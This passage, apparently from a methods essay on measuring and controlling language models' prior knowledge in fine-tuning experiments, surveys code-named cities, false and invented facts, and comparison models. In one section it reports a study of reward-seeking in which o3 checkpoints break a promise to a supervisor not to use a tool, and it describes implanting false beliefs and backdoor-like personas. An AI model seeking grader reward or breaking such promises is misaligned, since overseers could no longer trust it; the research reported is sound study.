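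Comparing pairs like this works better than asking a model to rate how well known each city is. In the smaller of the two models that Mozafari and colleagues tested, pairwise judgements correlated at 0.737 with mention counts, against 0.614 for ratings from 0 to 1,000. A "none of the above" option does little to reveal whether a model is guessing. Models in Abdallah and colleagues' experiments chose it only 11% of the time when it was the right answer.

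### Varying the wording

A model that answers "Paris" to one wording may answer "London" to another, so a prior measured with a single wording may not carry over to the others. The best-known scheme for grading what a model already knows deals with this by using ten prompts for each fact. It comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. Each prompt contained the same question after four randomly chosen examples of similar questions with answers. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, making 170 answers per fact. They then sorted the facts into four grades:

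| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not used for this grade | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not used for this grade | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about subjects such as people, places and companies. Grading each fact by a single greedy answer would have counted all the WeaklyKnown facts, and some of the MaybeKnown ones, as unknown. Using fewer than ten prompts also made the Unknown grade less reliable, because the model could answer more of the test questions graded Unknown after fine-tuning.

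The grades are useful for sorting thousands of facts but too coarse for subtracting a prior. Answers that a model gives in 1% and 40% of samples could both be graded WeaklyKnown, although they differ by 4.2 in log-odds. The low temperature also causes some weakly favoured answers to be graded Unknown.

Grades can also change by chance. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the same scheme to grade facts for Qwen2-7B, then repeated the grading without training the model. About 22% of the facts first graded MaybeKnown received a different grade the second time.

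This retest shows how easily noise can be mistaken for learning. After fine-tuning on other facts, 6,821 facts rose from the two lowest grades to MaybeKnown, but 5,285 made the same move when the researchers tested the untrained model twice. The rise to HighlyKnown is more convincing, because 3,618 facts from the two lowest grades reached it after fine-tuning and none did in the retest. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused a significant part of the changes. That seems right for the jumps to HighlyKnown, but much less so for the smaller moves.

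An experimenter should measure the base model twice and treat the difference between the two results as the size of the noise. The prompts must also be worded the same way before and after training, since otherwise a change of wording can look like an effect of the training data.

### Removing the identifying part

The methods so far measure how likely an answer is, but not why it is likely. A model may output "London" as a singer's birthplace because it has learned about the singer, or because "London" often follows "was born in". To tell the two apart, the experimenter can remove whatever identifies the subject and see whether the answer stays the same.

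Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, measured what GPT-2 XL already favoured by replacing the subject with "He", "She" or "It". They examined 1,209 facts that the model completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study fact recall. For 510 of them, the answer might have come from a shortcut. In 335 cases the model still ranked the answer highly when a pronoun replaced the subject, in 155 it could have guessed from the sound of a person's name, and in 20 both applied.

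The true number could be higher or lower than 510. A model may know that someone was born in London and also favour London by default, in which case the test flags an answer the model knows. The test can also miss a default when shortening the question changes its meaning. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL confidently gave London as the place where an invented band was formed. Their test did not flag this answer because, with the band's name removed, the model mostly answered with years instead of places.

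Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, used a closely related method on puzzles. They told Llama 3 to guess the answer to a coded-word puzzle before it had seen the coded word, and read the scores of the possible first tokens. They kept this prompt as close as possible to the real one, which reduces the risk of changing the question. When counting repeated letters in another task, the model did well if the answer was a multiple of ten but got most other numbers wrong every time, so someone who tested it only on 20, 30 and 40 letters would have wrongly concluded that it could count.

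For a hidden city, the equivalent is to keep the rest of the prompt about the GPS company but ask for the name of "one of the cities", with no code name. The base model's answers should be about the same as for City 50337. If they differ, the label itself is affecting them. It could do so because a five-digit number looks like a postcode, and postcodes beginning with 503 belong to places near Cologne in Germany and to Des Moines in the United States. Asking about several random numbers would show whether the choice of number changes the answers.

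### A worked case with fifty samples per fact

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured prior knowledge of each fact and then followed that fact through training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. The identifier for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before training, they asked the model for each identifier 50 times at a temperature of 1, and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the fact if at least one answer was right.

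The model's greedy answer was right for 2.8% of the terms before training and 71.9% after 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. Facts that the model had got right in at least one sample beforehand took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, compared with 11.4 for the others. Within the first group, facts with at least 10% correct samples took 1.0 epoch and the rest took 3.4.

However, most of the overall rise came from learning the training data rather than from latent knowledge, as one would expect when the data contain each answer explicitly. The facts that the model did not already answer correctly averaged 10.8 epochs, so only about 7% of them can have had a correct sample beforehand. By the end, the model had learned 69.7% of the facts that had none.

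The results were different for facts that were not in the training data. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes and proteins, and held back another 400. The model got 379 of the held-back identifiers wrong at the start, but it answered 22 of those correctly at some point during training. An experimenter who looked only at greedy answers might have concluded that learning some identifiers had taught the model others.

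A simpler explanation is that training on the general task probably made the model more likely to give answers it already favoured to some degree. Most of the improvement was among the about 40 held-back facts that had a correct sample before training, and there was almost none among the other 338. Identifiers are largely arbitrary, so learning one is little help in predicting another. The scoring also added to the measured improvement, because it counted a fact as correct if the model got it right after any one of 20 epochs.

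Fifty samples also leave some facts in the wrong group. A fact that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 39% chance of producing at least one correct answer in fifty samples, so some of the facts in the slower group were probably partly known too.

A single correct sample is much stronger evidence of knowledge for a Human Phenotype Ontology identifier than for a hidden city, where one "Paris" in 50 answers about City 50337 would be no evidence. The ontology has about 19,000 terms, so a model picking identifiers at random would have only about a 0.3% chance of giving the correct one in 50 tries. One correct identifier is therefore fair evidence that the model has stored something about that term, unless it gives the same identifier for many terms. Asking for an identifier without naming a term would reveal such defaults.

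## Choosing facts that the base model cannot guess

If the base model almost never gives the right answer by default, a right answer after fine-tuning is good evidence of learning, even when the prior is too small to measure exactly. Researchers have five main ways to arrange this, listed in order of how much of the prior they remove: hiding real things behind code names, teaching false facts about real things, inventing things, renaming a whole world, and controlling the pretraining. Each also takes away something that an experiment may need.

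### Real things under code names

A code name such as City 50337 hides only the subject of the question, so the model can still favour famous cities when it answers. The advantage of a code name over an invented city is that a model that identifies the real city can use everything it has already learned about the place.

Famous cities are easy to guess, while a model that has learned roughly where an obscure city is tends to name a famous neighbour instead. A few cities may avoid both problems. Few models would guess Perth, in Western Australia, for an unidentified city, but no larger city lies within 2,000 km of it, so a rough idea of the location should be enough to identify it. Reykjavik has a similar advantage. If a model trained on distances answered "Perth", it would be hard to attribute the answer to guessing. The experimenter would still have to check how often the base model says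 "Perth" when asked about a code name.

### False facts about real things

Teaching falsehoods is another way to avoid answers that the model already favours. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a real subject with a false fact. They used it to test ROME, a method that changes a single fact by adjusting the weights in one layer of a model. In one example, they edited a model to locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then placed the tower opposite St Peter's Basilica.

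They wanted false facts because Hase and colleagues had observed in 2021 that the standard tests often involved changing the model's answer to one it was already likely to give, which made editing look easier than it was. One of those tests consists of true facts, such as the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service. GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on it without any editing.

Each CounterFact record starts from a true fact, for example that Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues then drew a false answer from the answers to other questions of the same kind, so a city always replaces a city. For Gazi University, the false answer was Glasgow. The edit counts as a success if the model afterwards gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara. The score compares only these two answers, so a model that usually outputs "Istanbul" can still pass.

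A model may favour the false answer even before it is edited. GPT-2 XL gave the false answer the higher probability in 22.2% of the records (its score on the older test was the same by coincidence), and GPT-J, which is four times as large, did so in 16.3%. This is probably because the models had not learned many of the true facts. On average, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a probability only 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one. A model that has learned nothing about Gazi University may give Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara just because Glasgow appeared more often in its training data.

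Researchers still use CounterFact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests edits to GPT-J on 100 CounterFact records. If those records are typical, GPT-J favoured the false answer in about 16 of them before any editing. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping only the records for which the base model clearly favours the true answer.

CounterFact also includes a check that any fine-tuning experiment could borrow. Each record comes with questions about other subjects for which the old answer is still right. In the record for Gazi University, where the old answer is Ankara, one of these questions is where the Turkish Red Crescent has its headquarters. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on one false fact at a time. The model then favoured the new answer over the old one in 100% of the records, and in 96.6% of the tests that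 reworded the question. But it favoured the old answer in only 10.3% of the questions about other subjects, down from 83.0% before training. Training had changed the model's default, so that it mostly gave the new answer to any question of that kind. Tests limited to Gazi University would have missed this.

If the model already knows the true answer, that answer competes with the false one it is trained to give. Training may greatly raise the probability of the false answer without making it the more likely of the two, which then counts as a failure.

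### How hard it is to teach a falsehood

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well models absorb false facts of differing plausibility. For each of 24 facts, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The model typically began to answer as if the false fact were true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though the most implausible facts required more.

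Models only partly learned some of these facts. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model had learned.

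The base model's prior was a good predictor of how well training would work. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the base model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts in how often the trained model agreed with the falsehood. The base model's ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a much weaker predictor.

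The researchers were predicting each fact's probability after training. Facts with higher priors would end up with higher probabilities even if training added the same amount to the log-odds of every fact, so this correlation doesn't show that training has less effect on implausible facts. Testing that would require comparing the changes in log-odds.

A model may still correctly or incorrectly guess the outcome of events that took place after its training data ends. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and fine-tuned the model on versions in which they had not happened. Before fine-tuning, the model already tended to agree with the false versions, since a government that was in power when the training data ended is usually still in power. It also refused about half of the direct questions on such events, compared with 20% after fine-tuning,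 and the researchers scored only the answers it gave. This makes the comparison before and after fine-tuning less reliable for these facts.

Stating a falsehood in the prompt takes much less compute than training on it, but the effect is weaker. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models used a false fact in their work but often abandoned it in a debate. As a compromise, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model on documents, each paired with a prompt that states its false fact. This works better than prompting alone, but the model still abandons the fact under repeated challenge more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

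### Invented things

If the subject doesn't exist, the model has no true answer to overcome, but it is hard to find a name that belongs to nothing real. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) describe in detail how they found such names, which they needed to study how models internally represent statements the models have no knowledge of. Theirs is not a fine-tuning study, but the method would work for one.

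They collected real city names and broke each one into overlapping groups of three letters. A program counted how often each group followed another:

**probability that group *j* follows group *i* = number of times *j* follows *i* / number of times any group follows *i***

It then built new names by moving from group to group with these probabilities. The results include "Staakess", which looks like a place name but isn't one.

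Of 500 invented city names, 190 matched an entry in GeoNames, a large database of real places. The researchers then searched for the other 310 on Google and removed any that differed from a real city's name by only one or two letters, which left 219. The second check matters because a model could treat a near match as a misspelling and answer about the real city. For countries, the database check removed only 12 of 250 names, but the web search removed another 100.

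Even a name that passes both checks can suggest an answer, because the program copies the letter patterns of real names. "Staakess", for example, looks vaguely Dutch. If "g" often follows "bur" in the real names, some invented names will contain "burg" and look German. A model asked which language people speak in such a place could then answer "German" from the spelling alone.

Names of people raise the same problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) give Finland as an example country of birth for an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. Virtanen is one of the most common surnames in Finland. A model that had never seen a fact about her might well guess Finland, and then answer "Helsinki" when asked for the capital of her country of birth.

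If names are paired with facts at random, any hint a name gives about its fact is right only by chance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad randomly assigned their invented cities to invented countries. In a small experiment, a few lucky matches can still raise the score noticeably, so it helps to ask the base model the test questions first and replace any name for which it answers correctly too often.

Even when the subject is invented, the model may still prefer some answers over others. If an invented person was born in a real city, the model may say "Paris" by default. Models can also have a default answer to true-or-false questions. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked Qwen2.5-14B to sort statements into true, false and neither, it chose "false" too often.

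The main drawback of inventing things is that the model has no information about them beyond what the experimenter supplies. The hidden-city experiment therefore can't use an invented city, because the question "What city is City 50337?" would have no answer. Also, once researchers publish a dataset of invented names, later models may be pretrained on it, and the names would no longer be new to them.

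### The same world under two sets of names

An experimenter can also keep real-world facts and change all the names. For *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two matching sets of more than 6,000 documents. One set uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The renaming is consistent, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The researchers also altered dates.

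Because the two versions have the same structure, any question about one has an equally complex counterpart in the other. Gu and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores on the two the "knowledge advantage gap":

**gap = score with real names − score with invented names**

The study used 1,200 questions that each require several facts, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born. Answers were scored out of 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. Without any documents, the six models scored about 20 with real names and almost zero with invented ones. The gap of about 20 points is therefore what the models could answer from pretraining.

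In another task, the models had to get from one page to another by following links. When they could see only the links, their success rate was about 20 to 30 percentage points higher with real names, depending on the model. Their written reasoning shows that they used what they already knew about those names. With real names, GPT-5-mini mentioned people or places that it had not yet come across in 48% of its steps. For example, it might reason that a page about Ghent should lead to one about Brussels.

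The gap disappeared when the researchers gave the models the documents that contained the answer, along with some irrelevant ones. Some models even did better with invented names, probably because their knowledge of the real world no longer interfered. But when the models had to search for the documents first, a single search widened the gap slightly, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search system, which relies on a language model, was worse at finding the right documents under invented names. The gap therefore includes everything that familiar names make easier, such as finding information, as well as the answers a model already knew.

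Gu and colleagues supplied the documents at test time and did not fine-tune any models. But the same material would suit a fine-tuning experiment, with one copy of a model trained on each version. The copy trained on real names would start about 20 points ahead, so the experimenter would have to measure each copy's gain over its own score before training. Comparing the two gains would show whether familiar names also make new facts easier to learn.

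Metrovale has the same connections as Toronto, much as City 50337 has the same distances as Paris. In such an experiment, a model trained on thousands of these documents might identify Metrovale as Toronto and then draw on what it had already learned about Toronto. This risk does not arise when the documents are only in the prompt. Nobody has tested whether a trained model does this, but an experimenter could check by asking it what Metrovale is.

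### Controlling the pretraining

The most thorough option is to train a model from scratch, so that the experimenter chooses all of its training data. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park replaced each city's name with a random number of up to four digits and used no ordinary text in training, so the model had no prior knowledge favouring famous cities such as Paris.

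The training data consisted of answers to seven kinds of geometric question about cities, such as how far apart two cities are, what angle three of them form, or whether the line between one pair crosses the line between another. The model never saw the cities' coordinates. After training on all seven kinds, it had formed an internal map, and a simple regression could recover the cities' positions from it.

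Park then added 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of one kind of question that involved them. Park also mixed in some ordinary examples to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned. Park then tested whether the model could answer the other six kinds of question about Atlantis.

To score this, Park compared the model's errors with its own errors on Atlantis before fine-tuning and with its errors on the original cities. For questions with a numerical answer, the score is:

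**improvement = log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on original cities)**

A score of 0 means fine-tuning didn't help, and 1 means the model handles Atlantis as well as any other city. If the error was 1,000 at first, 100 after fine-tuning and 10 on the original cities, the score is 0.5. Like log-odds, this measure accounts for where the model started and counts equal ratios as equal progress.

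Fine-tuning on angles improved the model's answers to all the other kinds of question about Atlantis, but fine-tuning on distances improved only its answers about distances. When the training combined distances with another kind of question, the model did worse than it had after training on the better of the two alone. When Park tried to read the positions of the Atlantis cities from the model's internal map, the errors were nearly ten times as large if the fine-tuning had included distances.

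Park trained another model from scratch on data that included Atlantis, and it placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others. The trouble therefore came from adding the cities by fine-tuning, not from their location in the middle of an ocean.

Half of the training questions in the Ankara case were about distances, and in Park's experiment a model failed to make full use of distances even though no famous city was competing with the right answer. Fame may therefore not fully explain the Ankara result. The comparison is loose, though, because Park's model was tiny, with six layers, and had to learn new cities, whereas GPT-3.5 had to recognise a city it had already learned about. GPT-3.5 also learned to name several famous cities from distances and directions.

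The main drawback of this approach is that it usually limits researchers to small models. Few can afford to pretrain a large model just to control its prior, and a small one trained on geometry cannot answer questions in English. Chan and colleagues compromised by training small models on real text in which they had evened out how often each country appeared.

### What invented facts can hide

The main objection to removing the prior is that doing so can make models look less capable than they are. The best evidence for this comes from Balesni and colleagues, who tested whether models can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. They first used two invented facts, then one invented fact and one real one.

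For the version with two invented facts, the researchers made up 693 chains, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the combined question, which asks where the person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn how to answer it. They kept the combined questions about the other 243 chains for the test.

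The models had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Two changes to the training of Llama 3 8B did not help either, including one meant to make it store the two facts in the right order of layers.

In the other version, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only one invented fact about each person and relied on pretraining for the rest. For example, they might teach it that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then ask who created that person's favourite language. Averaged over 17 sets of facts and 63 kinds of question, the model answered about 20% correctly without written reasoning. It knew the real fact in about 65% of cases, so it answered correctly in roughly 30% of the cases where it had the knowledge to do so.

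| | Two invented facts | One invented, one real |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the invented facts | Nearly perfect | Over 99% |
| Recall of the real fact | None needed | About 65% |
| Combined question, no written reasoning | Chance level | About 20% |

A researcher who had used only invented facts would have wrongly concluded that these models cannot combine separately learned facts without written reasoning.

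When the fact is real, the model may already favour some of the possible answers, so some of the 20% could be guesswork. A model that always named the creator of Python would sometimes be right. Balesni and colleagues checked for this by comparing how well the model predicted the correct answers with how well it predicted randomly chosen ones. A model relying on a fixed default should predict both about equally well, but theirs predicted the correct answers much better. The check would not catch guesses based on people's names, such as guessing Finland from the surname Virtanen. But a surname doesn't reveal anyone's favourite programming language, so such guesses are unlikely to explain the whole result.

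The two versions also differ in ways unrelated to whether the facts are real. The researchers found that the learning rate, the number of epochs and varied wording did not explain the difference, but each set in the easier version had only about 20 facts to learn, compared with more than a thousand in the harder one.

Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It had difficulty when it learned the two facts separately during fine-tuning, as happens in many experiments that rely on invented facts. Similarly, Park's model handled Atlantis well when it was part of the pretraining but often poorly when fine-tuning added it later.

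### A rule for choosing

The experimenter should remove as much of the prior as possible without removing knowledge that the task requires, then measure what remains. The required knowledge depends on what the experiment is meant to show.

| Question | Facts to use | What to measure before training |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model connect the training data with something it already knows? | Real things under code names, avoiding the model's default answers | How often it gives each right answer |
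| Can training override what the model knows? | False facts about real things | The odds of the false answer against the true one |
| Can the model learn and use new facts? | Invented things, paired with their facts at random | Whether the names alone lead it to the answers |
| How much do familiar names help? | The same material under real and invented names | Its score on each version |
| How does pretraining affect later learning? | A small model trained from scratch | Its errors on the new items |

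If a model fails a test that uses only invented facts, the experimenter should repeat the test with one real fact before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

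## Training comparison models

An experimenter can use the base model to measure how probable each answer was before fine-tuning, but not how probable it would have become after fine-tuning on different facts, or on none. Subtracting the prior therefore doesn't remove the side effects of training, such as a greater tendency to name a city. To separate these from the effect of the facts, the experimenter has to train another copy of the base model on comparison data.

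Experimenters can train the comparison copy of the model on opposite facts (counterbalancing), similar data without the feature of interest (matched control data), or data whose information they have scrambled (placebo training). The right choice depends on which explanation they want to rule out.

### Opposite facts under one code name

Suppose an experimenter trains one copy of a model on Istanbul's distances and another on Ankara's, using the name City 50337 in both cases. The copy trained on Istanbul answers "Istanbul" 90% of the time, and the copy trained on Ankara does so 70% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

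An experimenter who trained only the Istanbul copy would attribute most of its 90% to the distances in its training data. Subtracting the prior would barely change that, because the base model can name any city in the world and might answer "Istanbul" only 2% of the time, which leaves 88 points. But the Ankara copy answers "Istanbul" 70% of the time after training on another city's distances, so the facts that distinguish Istanbul from Ankara account for only 20 points.

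Most of the other 70 points probably arise because both sets of distances point to Turkey and the model favours Istanbul among Turkish cities. The 20-point difference excludes that preference, but it also excludes anything both copies learned from their clues, such as that the city is in Turkey. If the other copy had trained on Tokyo's distances, it would probably almost never answer "Istanbul", and the difference would be close to 90 points. An experimenter should therefore pick a nearby city to test whether the model can tell neighbours apart, and a distant one to test whether it learned anything about the location.

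The same results in log-odds show how the preference compares with the facts. The two copies have log-odds of 2.2 and 0.8 for "Istanbul". If the two sets of distances push equally hard in opposite directions, then:

**log-odds of "Istanbul" = shared preference ± push from the facts**

The shared preference is the midpoint, 1.5, and the push from the facts is half the difference, 0.7, so the preference is about twice as strong. If the distances favoured neither city, this model would still answer "Istanbul" about 82% of the time.

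Counterbalancing also makes plain accuracy more informative. A model that always answers "Istanbul" is right every time in one copy and wrong every time in the other, so it averages 50% no matter how strong its preference is.

A stricter version uses two code names. One copy learns that City 50337 has Istanbul's distances and City 18204 has Ankara's, and the other copy learns the reverse. Because only the pairing differs, this removes any effect of the label itself, such as one caused by a number that resembles a postcode. However, a model that identifies one of the cities might get the other by elimination.

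### Opposite beliefs about a grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used counterbalancing to find out why a model behaves as it does (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They studied models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such a model might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it learned.

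The researchers separated them by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, about what each party prefers. They first tried documents about one party at a time. This failed when they tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, because behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One of these models, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was fine-tuned on documents about a fictional EU regulation favouring list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python). It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Someone who saw only the code might have concluded that the model was trying to please EU regulators.

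In the final design, one copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learns the exact reverse. The researchers gave each party about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, so that neither had an advantage in volume. They then measured how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

**gap = log-odds of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − log-odds of comprehensions when users prefer them**

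If a model already favours comprehensions, both copies will use them often, so that preference cancels out in the gap between them. A positive gap means that the model's output shifted towards what the grader prefers.

The method mostly identified the right party in the models with known aims. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points on short Python tasks. But the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. One likely reason is that the base model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, already leaned towards the grader. Counterbalancing had removed the preference for a coding style but not the preference for a party. Attributing a preference for a party to training therefore requires comparing the gap before and after training. That comparison did show a move towards users.

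The main results come from checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model, saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, although it needs the tool to finish a coding task. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other was trained on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

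| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Both columns are needed to interpret the results. Before fine-tuning on the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time and the early one well over 40% of the time. An experimenter who trained only the copies taught that the grader rewards finishing the task would have concluded that this belief had no effect on the late checkpoint and made the early one more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made the models more honest in general by drawing attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies largely cancels this side effect, because both trained on such documents.

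On coding style, the researchers trained 36 models for each of four checkpoints, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply absorb any document more readily.

The design swaps the parties' preferences but does not make their documents equally convincing. If the grader's documents are more believable than the users', both copies will lean towards the grader, and the gap will include that lean. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it cannot explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents. That seems right unless reinforcement learning also changes which documents a model finds believable. A gap of zero could mean either that the model has no tendency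 to favour the grader or that it failed to recall the documents during the task, as sometimes happened in the more complex settings.

### Similar data without the feature of interest

Some training data have no natural opposite. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to use the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s, even on subjects unrelated to place names.

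Betley and colleagues explain such results by what the training data imply about the speaker. In a related experiment, they trained the model to answer with obsolete 19th-century bird names, and it began to act as if it were living in that century, saying, for instance, that the US had 38 states. A modern assistant would be very unlikely to give only archaic names, so training favours a 19th-century character, which carries over to other questions.

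For the cities, this explanation depends on the names being out of date. But the names are also German, and they are names of places. A base model that already associates Germany with the Nazi period might bring up that period after training on any German names. Matched control data can separate these possibilities:

| Data for the comparison model | What they share with the former German names | What a similar result would mean |
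|---|---|---|
| Cities that are in Germany today | German place names, given as short answers | The names need not be out of date |
| The current Polish and Czech names of the same cities | The same places, given as short answers | The names need not be German |

Each comparison measures how much more often the original model shows the behaviour than the comparison model does. The two models should also be trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps.

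A loosely matched control rules out far fewer explanations. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) includes another German-cities model, which was trained to answer questions such as "Name a place related to the number 91" with names such as "Danzig". The model then produced German nationalist statements without being asked for them, although its training data contained no nationalist text. The study's comparison model was trained on 3,300 ordinary instructions with human-written responses. It can be used to test whether fine-tuning of any kind leads to nationalism, but not which feature of the city names is responsible, because the two datasets differ in subject, length and format.

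The bird names allow a much closer match. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) took both its archaic names and its comparison names, which are still in use, from the same 1838 book, so the two sets share a subject and a format. The researchers also found that mixing the two sets in one training run can strengthen the effect of the archaic names, apparently because the contrast makes it clearer what sets them apart. Control data should therefore be used to train a separate copy of the model, since adding them to the original training set changes the experiment.

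### Sports teams and politics

A comparison model can also overturn an obvious-looking conclusion. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model. Every training example was a question about the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to answer with teams from coastal US states (98 examples) and the other with teams from the American South (99 examples). Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

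Terry then asked nine political questions, chosen in advance, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9. The two fine-tuned models mostly gave similar answers, but both differed from the base model. The base model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally rated it at 1. The base model usually gave ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, a 5, while both fine-tuned models often gave it a 0. Both fine-tuned models also supported abortion, and they supported the right to bear arms more than the base model did.

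The southern and coastal models both became more supportive of gun rights, so the region of the teams cannot be the main reason. Without the coastal model, the southern model's shift would have looked like good evidence that training on southern teams also teaches southern politics.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, since the base model usually denies having any and the training data consist entirely of preferences. Fine-tuning may also have made the answers less coherent. When Terry asked the southern model to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, one of its replies was "My response should have been a 9". A third copy of the model, trained to name a favourite colour or vegetable, would help to separate the effect of sport from the effect of expressing opinions. If its political answers shifted in the same way, the shift would not be due to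 sport.

### Scrambled data

Placebo training keeps the form of the data and removes the information. For ordinary question-and-answer data, the experimenter shuffles the answers among the questions. The placebo model trains on the same words for the same number of steps, but with answers paired to questions at random.

In the earlier invented example, the probability of "Paris" rose from 0.30 to 0.56, and training contributed 1.1 in log-odds. Suppose that a placebo model, trained on scrambled distances, answers "Paris" 45% of the time. The contribution then splits in two:

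| | Probability of "Paris" | Log-odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | −0.85 | |
| Placebo model | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.65, from side effects |
| Model trained on the real distances | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.44, from the clues |

More than half of what looked like learning would have come from side effects.

Scrambling can leave some information in the data. If the hidden city is Paris and an experimenter shuffles its distances to 500 known cities, no single distance is reliable, but their average is unchanged. Most capitals and large cities are much closer to Paris than to Wellington, so a model could still infer from the average that the hidden city isn't in New Zealand. A better placebo uses a different, randomly chosen hidden city for each example, which makes the average uninformative too.

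### Random rewards

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a scrambled label is a random reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on maths problems. Normally a program rewards correct answers. In the placebo version, each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, whether right or wrong.

The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards give no feedback about which answers are right, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Without this placebo run, a researcher would attribute all 29.1 points to that feedback.

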